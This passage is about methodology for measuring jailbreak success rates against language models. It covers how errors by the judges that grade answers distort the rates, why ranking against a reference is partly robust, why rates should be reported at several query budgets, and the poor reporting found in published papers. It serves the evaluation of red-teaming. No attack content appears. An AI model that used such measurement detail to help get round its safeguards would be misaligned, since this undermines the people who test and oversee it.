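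The corrected rate depends heavily on the error rates assumed for the judges. If they wrongly flagged only 30% of one system's safe answers, the same 50% would mean a true rate of 37%. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference scored by the same judges, so it doesn't rely on absolute rates. When the judges make the same errors on both, the system and the reference are ranked in the right order, but a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 4.6. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that the errors may vary between systems and attacks, in which case they won't cancel evenly.

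Success rates also can't distinguish models that all score 100%, or all score 0%, as on the plain requests that Kapoor and colleagues used. Reporting the rate at several query budgets avoids much of this problem, because the models are likely to differ at some intermediate budget. It also distinguishes a model that always fails on a few requests from one that occasionally fails on all of them.

Readers can make these comparisons only if researchers publish the details. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. They found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.
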